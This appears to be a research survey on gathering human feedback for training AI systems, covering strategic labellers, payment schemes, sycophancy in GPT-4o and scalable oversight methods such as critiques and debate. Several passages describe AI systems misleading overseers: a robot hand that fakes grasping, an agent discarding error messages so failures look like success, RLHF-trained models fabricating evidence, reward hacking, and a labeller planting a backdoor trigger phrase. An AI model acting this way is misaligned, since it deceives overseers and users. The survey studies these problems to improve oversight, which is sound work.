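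In a 2017 experiment, Christiano and colleagues also asked about pairs on which several reward predictors disagreed. On some tasks, this led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. Asghari and colleagues got good results with nearly the same rule, so its success seems to depend on the task and on how well the predictors capture the system's uncertainty. Predictors may disagree about a pair because it is unusual, and learning about unusual outputs may not help with ordinary ones.

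The kind of query can also matter more than how each query is selected. In simulations by Mikkola and colleagues, random line queries beat carefully chosen comparisons.

Selecting questions helps less when random questions are already informative. If a random question gives half as much information as the best one, perfect selection can at most halve the number of questions needed. If only one question in a hundred is informative, selection could reduce the number up to a hundredfold. Early in training, comparing almost any two replies may reveal something about what an overseer wants. Later, the reward model can predict most answers, and pairs that would improve it become rare. This would explain why the reduction that Asghari and colleagues project grows with the number of comparisons, and why short tests may show no benefit. A developer with a few hundred questions to ask could reasonably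 pick them at random, if the outputs vary enough for people to tell them apart.

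## Do people answer honestly and consistently?

Suppose an overseer compares two replies about why the sea is salty and picks the one that wrongly claims salt evaporates with the water. If they had the information to judge correctly, they may have lied because they want the system to adopt that reply's style. They may have clicked without reading, or picked the friendlier reply when the developer wanted the more accurate one. Or they may have tried to answer the right question and made a mistake, in which case they might choose differently if asked again.

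The developer sees the same click in every case, but the remedies differ. Better pay may get someone to read the replies, but it won't help them understand which question the developer had in mind. Collecting more answers cancels out random slips but doesn't help if many people make the same mistake.

### Exaggerating to move the average

Three overseers rate how technical a system's explanations should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer trains the system to write at the average level. Their honest answers are 2, 4 and 6, which average 4. The third overseer answers 10 instead of 6, which raises the average to 5.3, closer to the level they want.

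If the developer uses the median, the result is 4 whether the third overseer answers 6 or 10. An answer below 4 would lower the median, which is the opposite of what that overseer wants. Nobody can gain by lying as long as people prefer levels closer to their ideal.

But the median doesn't reflect how far people's answers are from the middle. Suppose the honest answers are 4, 4 and 10, and each person's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance from their ideal. The median, 4, gives a total dissatisfaction of 36, while the average, 6, gives 24. If everyone were honest, the average would serve this group better.

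People can exaggerate in comparisons too, because the Bradley–Terry model treats frequent choices as strong preferences. An overseer who slightly prefers technical replies, and would honestly pick them 60% of the time, can pick them every time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that exaggerating benefits the overseer when a developer pools everyone's comparisons to train one reward model. The benefit grows with the exaggeration, so overseers whose honest choices vary have less influence than those who always choose the same kind of reply.

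### What honesty costs

A training method is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not. One of their examples works like this:

| | Detail | Friendliness |
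|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply B | 0.75 | 0 |

One labeller values only detail and the other values only friendliness. If both are honest, response A has a total value of 1 and response B has 0.75, so the system writes A. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike friendliness as much as they like detail, their reported value for A falls from 0.5 to 0. The totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the system writes B. The first labeller's real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other labeller's falls from 0.5 to 0.

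Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic labeller can make one of these methods lose almost all the value it could have achieved. The labeller does this by claiming to care strongly about a feature that nobody, including the labeller, cares about.

In the worst case, any strategyproof method with k labellers achieves only 1/k of the best possible average value, or 1% with a hundred labellers, however much data it has. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular labeller or always choose between the same two options. The first kind does badly when everyone else disagrees with that labeller, and the second does badly when both options are poor.

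Developers can avoid this limit if they know more about the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating separately how much weight each labeller gives to each feature of a reply, then taking the median weight for each feature. The method chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights within a margin of error around the estimates. A labeller can still gain a little by lying, because the estimates are imperfect, but the maximum gain halves when each labeller answers four times as many comparisons.

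This requires many answers, because part of the guaranteed limit on the shortfall from the best policy grows in proportion to k/√n, where k is the number of labellers and n is the number of comparisons each one answers. To keep that part constant with twice as many labellers, each has to answer four times as many comparisons, so the developer needs eight times as many in total. The proof also assumes that the system can set every feature independently, so the guarantee doesn't apply if, for example, replies can't become more detailed without becoming longer.

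It is unclear how many labellers would lie. A paid worker who will never use the system has little reason to, but a user with strong political views might. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe a more hostile case, in which a labeller prefers harmful replies whenever a certain phrase appears, so that the phrase later triggers harmful behaviour. They were unsure how feasible this would be.

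### Paying for honest answers

Developers can also pay people in a way that rewards honesty, which is easiest when the developers can check the answers later. Suppose an overseer estimates the probability that a claim is true, and the developer pays $1 minus the square of the error. An overseer who believes the probability is 70% earns 79 cents on average by saying so, but only 70 cents by claiming to be certain. A payment rule is called a *proper scoring rule* if people expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe.

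Some judgments, such as which of two explanations is clearer, can't be checked against a known answer. *Peer prediction* therefore pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. A simple version would pay two overseers whenever they agree, but they could then earn the full amount by both always picking the first reply.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a better rule, which rewards an answer for helping to predict someone else's. Suppose a predictor gives a second overseer a 50% chance of choosing reply A, and raises this to 80% after seeing the first overseer's answer. The first overseer then scores ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, if the second chooses A, and ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92, if the second chooses B. If the 80% prediction is accurate, the first overseer's average score is 0.19. A random answer wouldn't change the prediction, so it would score zero. However,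 the paper applies the rule to answers from language models, not to paying people.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment rule for comparisons. Suppose Rosa compares replies A and B. A second person compares a third reply, C, with B, and another person compares C with A. Rosa's payment depends on all three answers:

| The other two people's answers | Payment if Rosa picks A | Payment if Rosa picks B |
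|---|---|---|
| C is better than B but worse than A | +2 | −2 |
| C is better than A but worse than B | −2 | +2 |
| C is better than both, or worse than both | 0 | 0 |

If Rosa really prefers A, her preference is some evidence that A is good and B is bad, so she should expect C to do better against B than against A. Suppose she thinks C has a 60% chance of beating B and a 40% chance of beating A. On average, she then earns 0.4 by telling the truth, loses 0.4 by lying, and breaks even by picking at random.

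Chen and colleagues prove that under their payment rule, each person earns most by being honest if everyone else is honest. No other strategy that everyone might settle on pays more, although everyone would earn just as much by reporting the opposite of what they think. The developer may need up to six times as many comparisons so that each one has suitable partners. When the researchers tested the rule on data about people's tastes in sushi and music, honesty still earned more than misreporting, even though the data didn't perfectly fit their assumptions.

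The rule assumes that people's answers are noisy signs of one shared ranking. Someone who knows their taste is unusual, or who notices an error that most people miss, can't expect others to agree, so an honest answer may lose them money. Peer prediction can reward honest reporting, but it doesn't correct mistakes that most people make.

It can also encourage collusion. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) cites a proof that when two people answer a single yes-or-no question, any rule of this kind that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an equilibrium in which they reveal nothing and earn more. The paper also notes a concern that such payments could lead honest people to start gaming the system.

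Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, recommend having a trusted evaluator check some of the answers. People earn a reward for agreeing with the evaluator when their answer is checked, and are paid regardless when it isn't. The researchers show that this gives stronger incentives than many peer-prediction rules, with fewer checks. Suppose careful reading takes effort that an overseer values at 5 cents, and raises their agreement with an expert from 50% to 80%. If the developer checks one answer in ten, the bonus for agreeing has to exceed 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.3), or about $1.67. On matters of taste, however, this bonus pays people to guess what the expert likes.

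### Passing the work to a language model

Casper and colleagues noted that developers often pay labellers per example, which rewards cutting corners. Language models make cutting corners much easier. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They flagged people who admitted using a language model, who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, or who pasted something for every open-ended question. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site popular with researchers, and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

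These are estimates, because nobody knows for certain who used a language model. But even if actual use were half as high, a developer could hardly treat such answers as human judgement. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may not have been separate people.

Some traditional checks still worked, while others failed. Only 67.4% of the suspected users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others, perhaps because the suspected users clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading. But they took a median of about ten minutes to finish, against six for everyone else, so rejecting unusually quick answers would have missed many of them.

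Xu and Malkin also blocked copying and pasting for one group on Mechanical Turk. They estimated that at least 27.5% of this group still used a language model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. Asking people not to use AI seemed to work on Prolific, where the researchers found no suspected cases among the 50 people asked. But the basic version had only four suspected cases, so the difference could be chance.

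The study covers written survey answers. It is harder to catch someone who copies a language model's choice between two replies, because a click has no writing style. Checking whether labellers agree with each other could rate someone who cheats this way above an expert. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a case where GPT-4's answers were more closely related to a human labeller's than two experts' answers were to each other.

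To solve this, they have a language model answer the same questions, then look for agreement between labellers that the model's answers don't explain. Among the pairs where the model picks reply A, the method measures how often two labellers agree on the same question, then subtracts how often one's answer to a question matches the other's answer to a different question. Two labellers who copy the model will answer "A" every time, so both rates are 100% and they score zero. Two careful people might each pick A in 70% of these pairs and agree on the same question 75% of the time. Their answers to different questions would match only 58% of the time, so they would score 0.75 − 0.58 = 0.17.

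Zhang and colleagues tested this on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot replies, after replacing some of the labellers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, while others answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. An original labeller scored higher than a cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for four other methods. The test used fairly old language models, and the check works best when the developer uses the same model as the cheats. The check may also miss people who form their own judgement and then blend it with the model's.

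*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes that developers who collect feedback from ordinary users show them replies from two models, one known to be better than the other. Users who keep preferring the weaker model's replies are probably not paying attention, so the developer can give their answers less weight. This could also penalize users who have a good reason for their unusual preferences.

### Liking a reply and benefiting from it

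People can answer honestly and carefully but still answer a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had become noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

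The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, which probably amplified the problem.

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply. Someone who is angry with a friend may sincerely like a reply that takes their side, even if it makes the quarrel worse. Checking ratings for lies or carelessness wouldn't catch this problem, because users can reward sycophancy while rating honestly.

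The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between replies and how they used the product. The results were good because these measures also depended largely on what users liked. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

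This doesn't prove that the thumbs ratings caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with a version of the update that left out the thumbs ratings.

Paid labellers can misunderstand a question too. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so asking the same question again won't reveal the misunderstanding. A developer has to ask labellers what they meant, or replace "helpful" with something more specific.

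### How often do people agree?

Studies have measured agreement for several kinds of query, including some of the experiments in earlier sections:

| Query | Who answered | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of chatbot replies | Same person, three days apart | 74% for "much better", 59% for "slightly better" |
| Comparison of chatbot replies | Different people in the experiment with prices | About 67% |
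| Score from 0 to 100 for a reply | Same person, nearly identical prompts and replies | Less than 15 points apart in 80% of pairs |
| Score from 0 to 100 for how harmful a request is | Same person, same request in different words | Within 15 points in 71% of pairs |
| Score from 1 to 5 for how polished or detailed an answer is | Two researchers | 0.63 for polish, 0.47 for detail, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect |
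| Marking disliked words | Different people | Almost none beyond chance |

The two figures for scores from 0 to 100 come from Ghafouri and colleagues, and those for scores from 1 to 5 come from Xu and Malkin. The table can't show which query is most reliable, because the people, tasks and measures differed. For example, two people who choose at random between two replies agree half the time, so 67% agreement is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. That is lower than the 0.47 for detail.

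In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared ratings and rankings of the same replies. The two methods implied different preferences about 60% of the time, for both people and language models. People tended to give higher ratings to replies packed with information, but favoured accuracy when comparing two replies. The form of the question seems to have changed what they paid attention to. Ghafouri and colleagues note that psychologists reported similar reversals in 1971, when people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option a higher score.

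Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistencies in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help. Another person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

The researchers think these have different causes. A greeting gives people little to have an opinion about, so they may choose any number, while a neutral reply about a controversial person can seem balanced one day and evasive the next. Letting people say they have no opinion would help with the greeting. The researchers cite evidence that survey results change dramatically when people have this option.

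These examples are extreme, and it is harder to say how common such inconsistency is. The researchers report that a typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores in 56% of their own pairs, but that only 20% of all pairs conflicted. Both figures can be right only if the annotators with the most pairs were much more consistent than the rest.

Wording can also change people's answers. In PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful requests, one person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. When the wording changed but the meaning didn't, 16.7% of the pairs of scores differed by more than 30 points. These scores covered only three pairs of requests, so the figure could be quite different for other requests.

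### Order, length and style

The order of the options can influence people's choices. Suppose overseers pick the first of two equally good replies 60% of the time. If a developer always shows the new system's reply first, the new system will seem to win 60% of comparisons against an equally good old one. Showing the replies in random order brings this back to 50%, though each answer still carries less information than it would without the bias.

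Shuffling the order of replies doesn't remove a preference for long or confident ones, because their length and tone stay the same in any position. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that people give more positive feedback when a model sounds confident, even if it is wrong. They also report that labellers asked to find replies that met certain rules sometimes favoured evasive ones. The earlier tests with assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites showed the same weakness in language models that judge replies.

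A developer can give people the same kind of test. If people prefer a longer version that adds nothing, the developer can lower the rewards for length. But a penalty on every extra word could remove something readers need, such as an explanation of evaporation in a reply about the sea.

### Why more answers don't remove a shared bias

Suppose a short reply is really 2 points better than a long one on a 100-point scale, and overseers judging the difference make random errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. In one case, these are their only errors. In the other, they all also give the long reply 5 extra points because they take length as a sign of effort.

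| Number of judgements | Chance of choosing the wrong reply, random errors only | Chance with the shared bias as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 56% |
| 100 | 16% | 93% |
| 10,000 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

Averaging 100 judgements reduces the random error from 20 points to 2, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.2. The shared bias stays at 5 points, so the long reply still appears to be 3 points better, and asking more people only makes the developer more confident in this wrong result. A reward model trained on these answers would learn to reward length, and the policy would then write longer replies.

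Even a small shared error limits how accurate a large crowd's average can be. If a tenth of the variance in people's errors is common to everyone, no number of people can give a more accurate average than ten people whose errors are independent.

Inconsistency can also push results in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more inconsistent PluriHarms annotators tended to give lower harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65. They concluded that careless or unstable answers make requests look less harmful. Another possible explanation is that annotators who score almost every request near 100 have little room to vary, so they look consistent. The researchers say it is still unknown whether removing inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

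### Error or a difference in values?

Suppose 60 of 100 overseers pick a detailed reply and 40 pick a brief one. Everyone may be unsure and pick the detailed reply 60% of the time, or 60 people may always want detail and 40 always want brevity. Asking each person only once can't distinguish between these explanations.

When people split 60–40 between two answers, asking everyone again can show whether they are unsure or have firm but different preferences. If everyone is unsure, with a 60% chance of choosing the more popular answer each time, they will give the same answer twice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If their preferences are firm, they will do so every time. People may remember their first answer, so the developer should wait before asking again and mix in other questions.

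If the split is random error, averaging the answers gives a better estimate of what everyone wants. If people have different values, a reply of medium length may please nobody, and the developer could let users choose or train the system to adapt to each of them. But people who consistently give different answers may also have understood the question differently, for example if one group assumed that the replies were for children. The developer would then need to ask a clearer question before adapting the system to either group.

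Repeating even a small share of the questions would provide some of this information, but the most widely used RLHF datasets seldom record the same person judging the same reply twice.

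## What can be asked when the overseer cannot see or judge the work?

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers used human comparisons of video clips to teach a simulated robot to grasp objects. The robot put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. People who preferred these clips answered honestly but were wrong about what had happened.

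The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This worked because somebody had noticed the trick and knew what information was missing. An overseer who sees only a summary of the thousand commands a system has run is less likely to notice a trick or know what information is missing.

### Rewarding what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches a system when overseers see only part of its behaviour. In their model, an overseer sees some evidence o, forms a belief B about what happened, and values the output accordingly:

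Apparent value of o = Σ B(s given o) × r(s)

Here r(s) is the real value of a course of events s, and the sum is over every course of events that might have happened. The overseer then answers comparison questions according to the Bradley–Terry model, using apparent values instead of real ones.

Suppose an AI agent is asked to install a program, and the overseer sees only a log. The agent can install it normally, so that any errors appear in the log, install it with an added command that discards error messages, or skip the installation. Installation succeeds 60% of the time. The overseer values a success at 4, a failure at −4 and skipping at 0. Discarding error messages makes later problems harder to fix, so it lowers the value of a success or a failure by 1.

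If the agent discards the messages and the installation fails, the log is empty, just as if the agent had skipped the job. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log means the installation failed. The overseer therefore values an empty log at 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.5. The overseer also assumes that every success is an ordinary one, worth 4.

| What the agent does | Real average value | Apparent average value |
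|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Installs and discards errors | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.5 |

RLHF therefore teaches the agent to discard errors, which is in fact the worst of the three options. If β is 1 and the overseer compares an empty log that hides a failure with a log that shows one, they prefer the empty log 97% of the time. If they knew what had happened, they would prefer the log that shows a failure 73% of the time. The result holds even with unlimited comparisons, and it also applies to direct preference optimization, which learns from the same answers.

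Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The learned policy looks better to overseers than the best policy does, and they overestimate it by a larger amount. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive, because training reinforces whatever gets better answers from overseers.

A more suspicious overseer would solve this problem. If they thought an empty log had more than an 80% chance of hiding a failure, installing normally would look best. But suspicion can cause a different mistake. Suppose the installation succeeds only 20% of the time, so the agent should skip it, and the overseer thinks an empty log has a 90% chance of hiding a failure. Skipping then appears to be worth −4.5, while the real and apparent values of installing normally are both −2.4. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

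In *overjustification*, a policy does its job less well in order to correct an overseer's low opinion of it. The researchers compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that whenever RLHF and the overseer's real values favour different policies, the learned policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same evidence. It also leaves out systems that report on their own work, though such reports could give a system another way to influence what overseers believe.

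### Working out what the overseer believed

If a developer knows what the overseer believed happened, they can treat the overseer's answer as a judgment of that instead of what really happened. A vote for the robot hand would then count as a vote for grasping. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations of software installation, with a formula in place of the overseer. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four, while the version that took beliefs into account found the best policy in three. The researchers attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the answers did not provide enough information to determine the right policy.

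In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent discarded error messages. Comparing logs cannot reveal that the overseer values the two cases differently, so a reward function that strongly favours discarding messages on successful installations could fit every answer the overseer gives.

A developer also can't realistically know what probability an overseer gives to every possible course of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program works or has a security flaw. The developer needs to know which features matter to the overseer, how strongly each output really has them, and how strongly the overseer thinks it has them. The method assumes that an output's value is the sum of the values of its features.

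Suppose an overseer gives 5 points to a program that works and seems safe, and −3 to another working program because they notice a security flaw. The developer can infer that working is worth 5 points and a flaw is worth −8. If the overseer missed a flaw in the first program, the developer can correct its score from 5 to −3.

This works only if the overseer has noticed a flaw at least once. Otherwise, their answers don't show how much flaws matter, and a reward function that gives 8 points for a flaw fits them as well as one that penalizes it. The overseer can still miss many other examples of the flaw.

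One difficulty is that a developer who knows which programs have flaws could simply tell the overseer. Lang and Forré hope to avoid this by using the internal representations of a large AI model, which may contain the relevant features even if nobody can list them. The developer would fit a reward function to the model's representation of what the overseer believed, then apply it to the model's representation of the full behaviour.

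If the overseer's only problem is missing information, the developer could show the model only what the overseer saw. If the overseer also fails to understand some of what they saw, the developer could tell the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of the model. The earlier version's blind spots might or might not match the overseer's. The researchers describe this proposal as preliminary and did not test it.

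### Did RLHF teach models to mislead people?

An overseer can also have all the evidence but lack the time or skill to judge it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes this worse. Thirty-five experienced readers checked answers to questions about long stories, with three minutes per answer and access to the story. Ten students checked Python programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run each one on their own tests.

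The researchers trained small language models and had people judge their outputs before and after RLHF. They used two reward models for the stories. For the programs, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study showed that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | People's error rate before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
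|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward based on two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people's approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setting, but the outputs were barely more accurate. The models got better at making up evidence and at giving consistent arguments for wrong answers. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so laziness doesn't explain the results.

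The experiment was an important early test with real people, but a later reanalysis in ICLR Blogposts found serious problems with the training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the reward models were never given the stories, so they could reward an argument only for how plausible it sounded. The model that answered the questions was usually given only the beginning of a story. GPT-4o judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question.

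The reanalysis then repeated the training with the general reward model, using the full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The newer model learned little when the original gaps in information remained, although its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The reanalysis reran only one of the three settings and did not use the human evaluators. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut short.

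So the 2024 results are poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. They are more useful for showing what happens when the reward can't depend on the truth, which was also the problem when people judged the robot hand by watching it.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. In a marketplace scenario, it also increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to give a false impression. Satisfaction and misleading language can therefore rise together, but these results don't show how many people would believe the replies.

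### When is checking easier than doing the work?

Training on human judgement is most attractive when people can recognize good work that they couldn't produce. Finding that 8,633 is 89 × 97 takes up to 24 trial divisions by primes, but checking it takes only one multiplication. Similarly, OpenAI reports that under an hour of human comparisons produced a more elegant simulated backflip in 2017 than a reward function that took two hours to write by hand.

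Work is harder to check when it must have no faults. One security flaw is enough to make a program unsafe, but an overseer has to examine the whole program to be sure it has none. An overseer also has to read the original text to check that a summary leaves out nothing important. Even before RLHF, the readers in the 2024 experiment were wrong on about 41% to 43% of answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

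A fault is often much easier to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. Developers can therefore use AI systems to turn a hard question into one that the overseer has a better chance of answering:

| Query | Example from the installation | What the overseer has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of a criticism | "Is it true that line 212 discards error messages?" | Whether one stated fault is real |
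| Choice between arguments | "Who is right: the system that says the program was installed, or the one that says it wasn't?" | Which case stands up better to the other |
| Question about one part | "Does the program start when you run this command?" | One result that contributes to the whole |

### Is this criticism valid?

In the first of these queries, the developer has an AI system look for faults and asks the overseer whether each criticism is right. An overseer who would never have found line 212 in a long record can look at it once a criticism points there, and see what it does. They would then know that the empty log hid a failure, and would prefer the visible failure.

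Lang and Forré cite evidence from 2022 that AI-written criticisms helped people find flaws in summaries they would otherwise have missed. In a much larger recent trial, organizers of the AI conference AAAI-26 added AI-written reviews to the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and the people who supervise reviewing. Respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The reviewing system also caught more of the errors that researchers had planted in papers than an ordinary language model did.

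But people's opinions of the AI reviews don't show whether the reviews helped anyone judge a paper correctly. The AI also misread some equations and tables, and had trouble telling serious problems from minor ones. Severity matters for training because counting valid criticisms, like counting edits, would penalize a reply more for three clumsy sentences than for one dangerous error.

The method works only if the critic can find the important faults and has an incentive to report them. A critic that sees the same log as the overseer can't see commands that are missing from it. If the critic reports nothing, the work may be good, or the critic may have failed. Rewarding a critic whenever people accept its criticisms also brings back the original problem, since the critic could learn to write objections that merely sound right. One solution is to let another system answer the critic.

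### Which side has the better argument?

In *debate*, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge decides which is right. If training rewards the winner, each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. An overseer doesn't have to find the flaw in a false answer if the opposing system can find and explain it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 507 people in five groups, with questions about little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether the United States government of the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only explored the idea. Roughly half the people in each group started with a correct general belief about their topic, and the rest with a false one.

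In the main debate group, each person chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Another group had a single AI adviser, which argued for whichever statement the researchers assigned it, true or false.

| Group | Correct before | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
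| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give. If some of its members were guessing and were unlucky, a second guess would have brought the group closer to 50% without any debate. The groups also differed by only about 9 percentage points afterwards, which could easily be chance with around a hundred people in each.

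*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an earlier experiment with a clearer contrast between debate and a single adviser. People judged factual claims about COVID-19, and debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. The gain was about 7 points for both sceptics and people with mainstream views. A single adviser lowered accuracy among people with mainstream views from 63.4% to 55.9%, leaving them 15 points behind those who read debates.

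The single adviser is meant to resemble ordinary RLHF, in which a system presents its own answer and a person judges it. But researchers often tell advisers in such experiments to argue for a false answer. If a real adviser were right 90% of the time, people who always believed it would also be right 90% of the time, far more often than the people who read debates in either experiment. Debate is more useful when nobody knows whether an adviser can be trusted.

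Developers can get more accurate verdicts from debates by changing how they collect them. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate brought no improvement. Across the debate and discussion groups, 75.0% of verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct, compared with 61.3% of all verdicts. However, fewer than three in ten verdicts were that confident, and they may have been on easier questions.

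A judge who has to pick a winner will reward one side even if both are wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this by having its AI judge separately mark each debater as correct or incorrect. In one debate about a programming problem, the judge marked both incorrect, with 0.70 confidence in each verdict. A developer could let human judges mark each debater separately too.

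Debate assumes that a true answer is easier to defend to the judge than a false one. This assumption may fail if a false argument is so long and tangled that even the opponent can't find the faulty step. It also depends on what the debaters know. Carro and colleagues cite evidence that debate helps when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't, but doesn't consistently help otherwise. They also cite a finding that it helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

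AI judges got mixed results. When not told what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This matters because developers who want many verdicts will be tempted to use AI judges instead of people.

Neither human result shows what would happen after long training. In the 2026 experiment, the researchers instructed the debaters to argue for an answer but didn't train them on the judges' verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) did train systems on a judge's verdicts, but the judge was an AI. One system proposed a solution, another criticized it, and the first replied before the judge decided. Compared with ordinary training on AI feedback, this reduced *reward hacking*, in which a system gets high scores without doing the task well. In other work that Carro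 and colleagues cite, debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A developer would need to know which effect is stronger with human judges.

### Asking about one part

A developer can also divide a task into parts that people can check. For example, they could ask whether a program starts, whether it shows the right version number, and whether any command discarded error messages, instead of asking whether the installation succeeded. Each of these questions takes less time and expertise to answer than the original. Different people can answer them, so nobody has to understand the whole task.

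There is less evidence from studies with people for this approach than for debate. *RubricsTree* found that splitting health criteria into yes-or-no questions made an automated grader agree more closely with experts, but people's own judgements might not improve as much. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment closer to what an overseer would do. Participants checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching online, and one group also got step-by-step research guidance from GPT-4. When giving such guidance, a system that doesn't recognize its own mistake may direct people to check everything else.

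This went wrong for some programs in the 2024 experiment. Each test checks one small part of a program's behaviour, and the students typically wrote only a few. After RLHF, some faulty programs passed every test a student had written, even though the models had not been trained on those tests. Training on the two simplest tests had apparently been enough for the models to produce programs that passed other simple ones.

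Suppose a program gives the wrong result for 10% of possible inputs. Three tests chosen at random will all miss the fault 73% of the time, but 34 will all miss it only 3% of the time. If the program fails only on large numbers and people test only small ones, though, even a thousand tests won't find the fault. So the developer should choose some of the checks in a way the system can't predict, and make sure they include difficult cases.

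Small errors also add up. If an overseer judges each step of a 20-step argument correctly 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of judging all 20 correctly is only 36%. Some faults don't belong to any one part. For example, a report can mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true. To catch that, somebody has to ask what is missing, and the overseer often can't answer.

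## How cheap are the answers?

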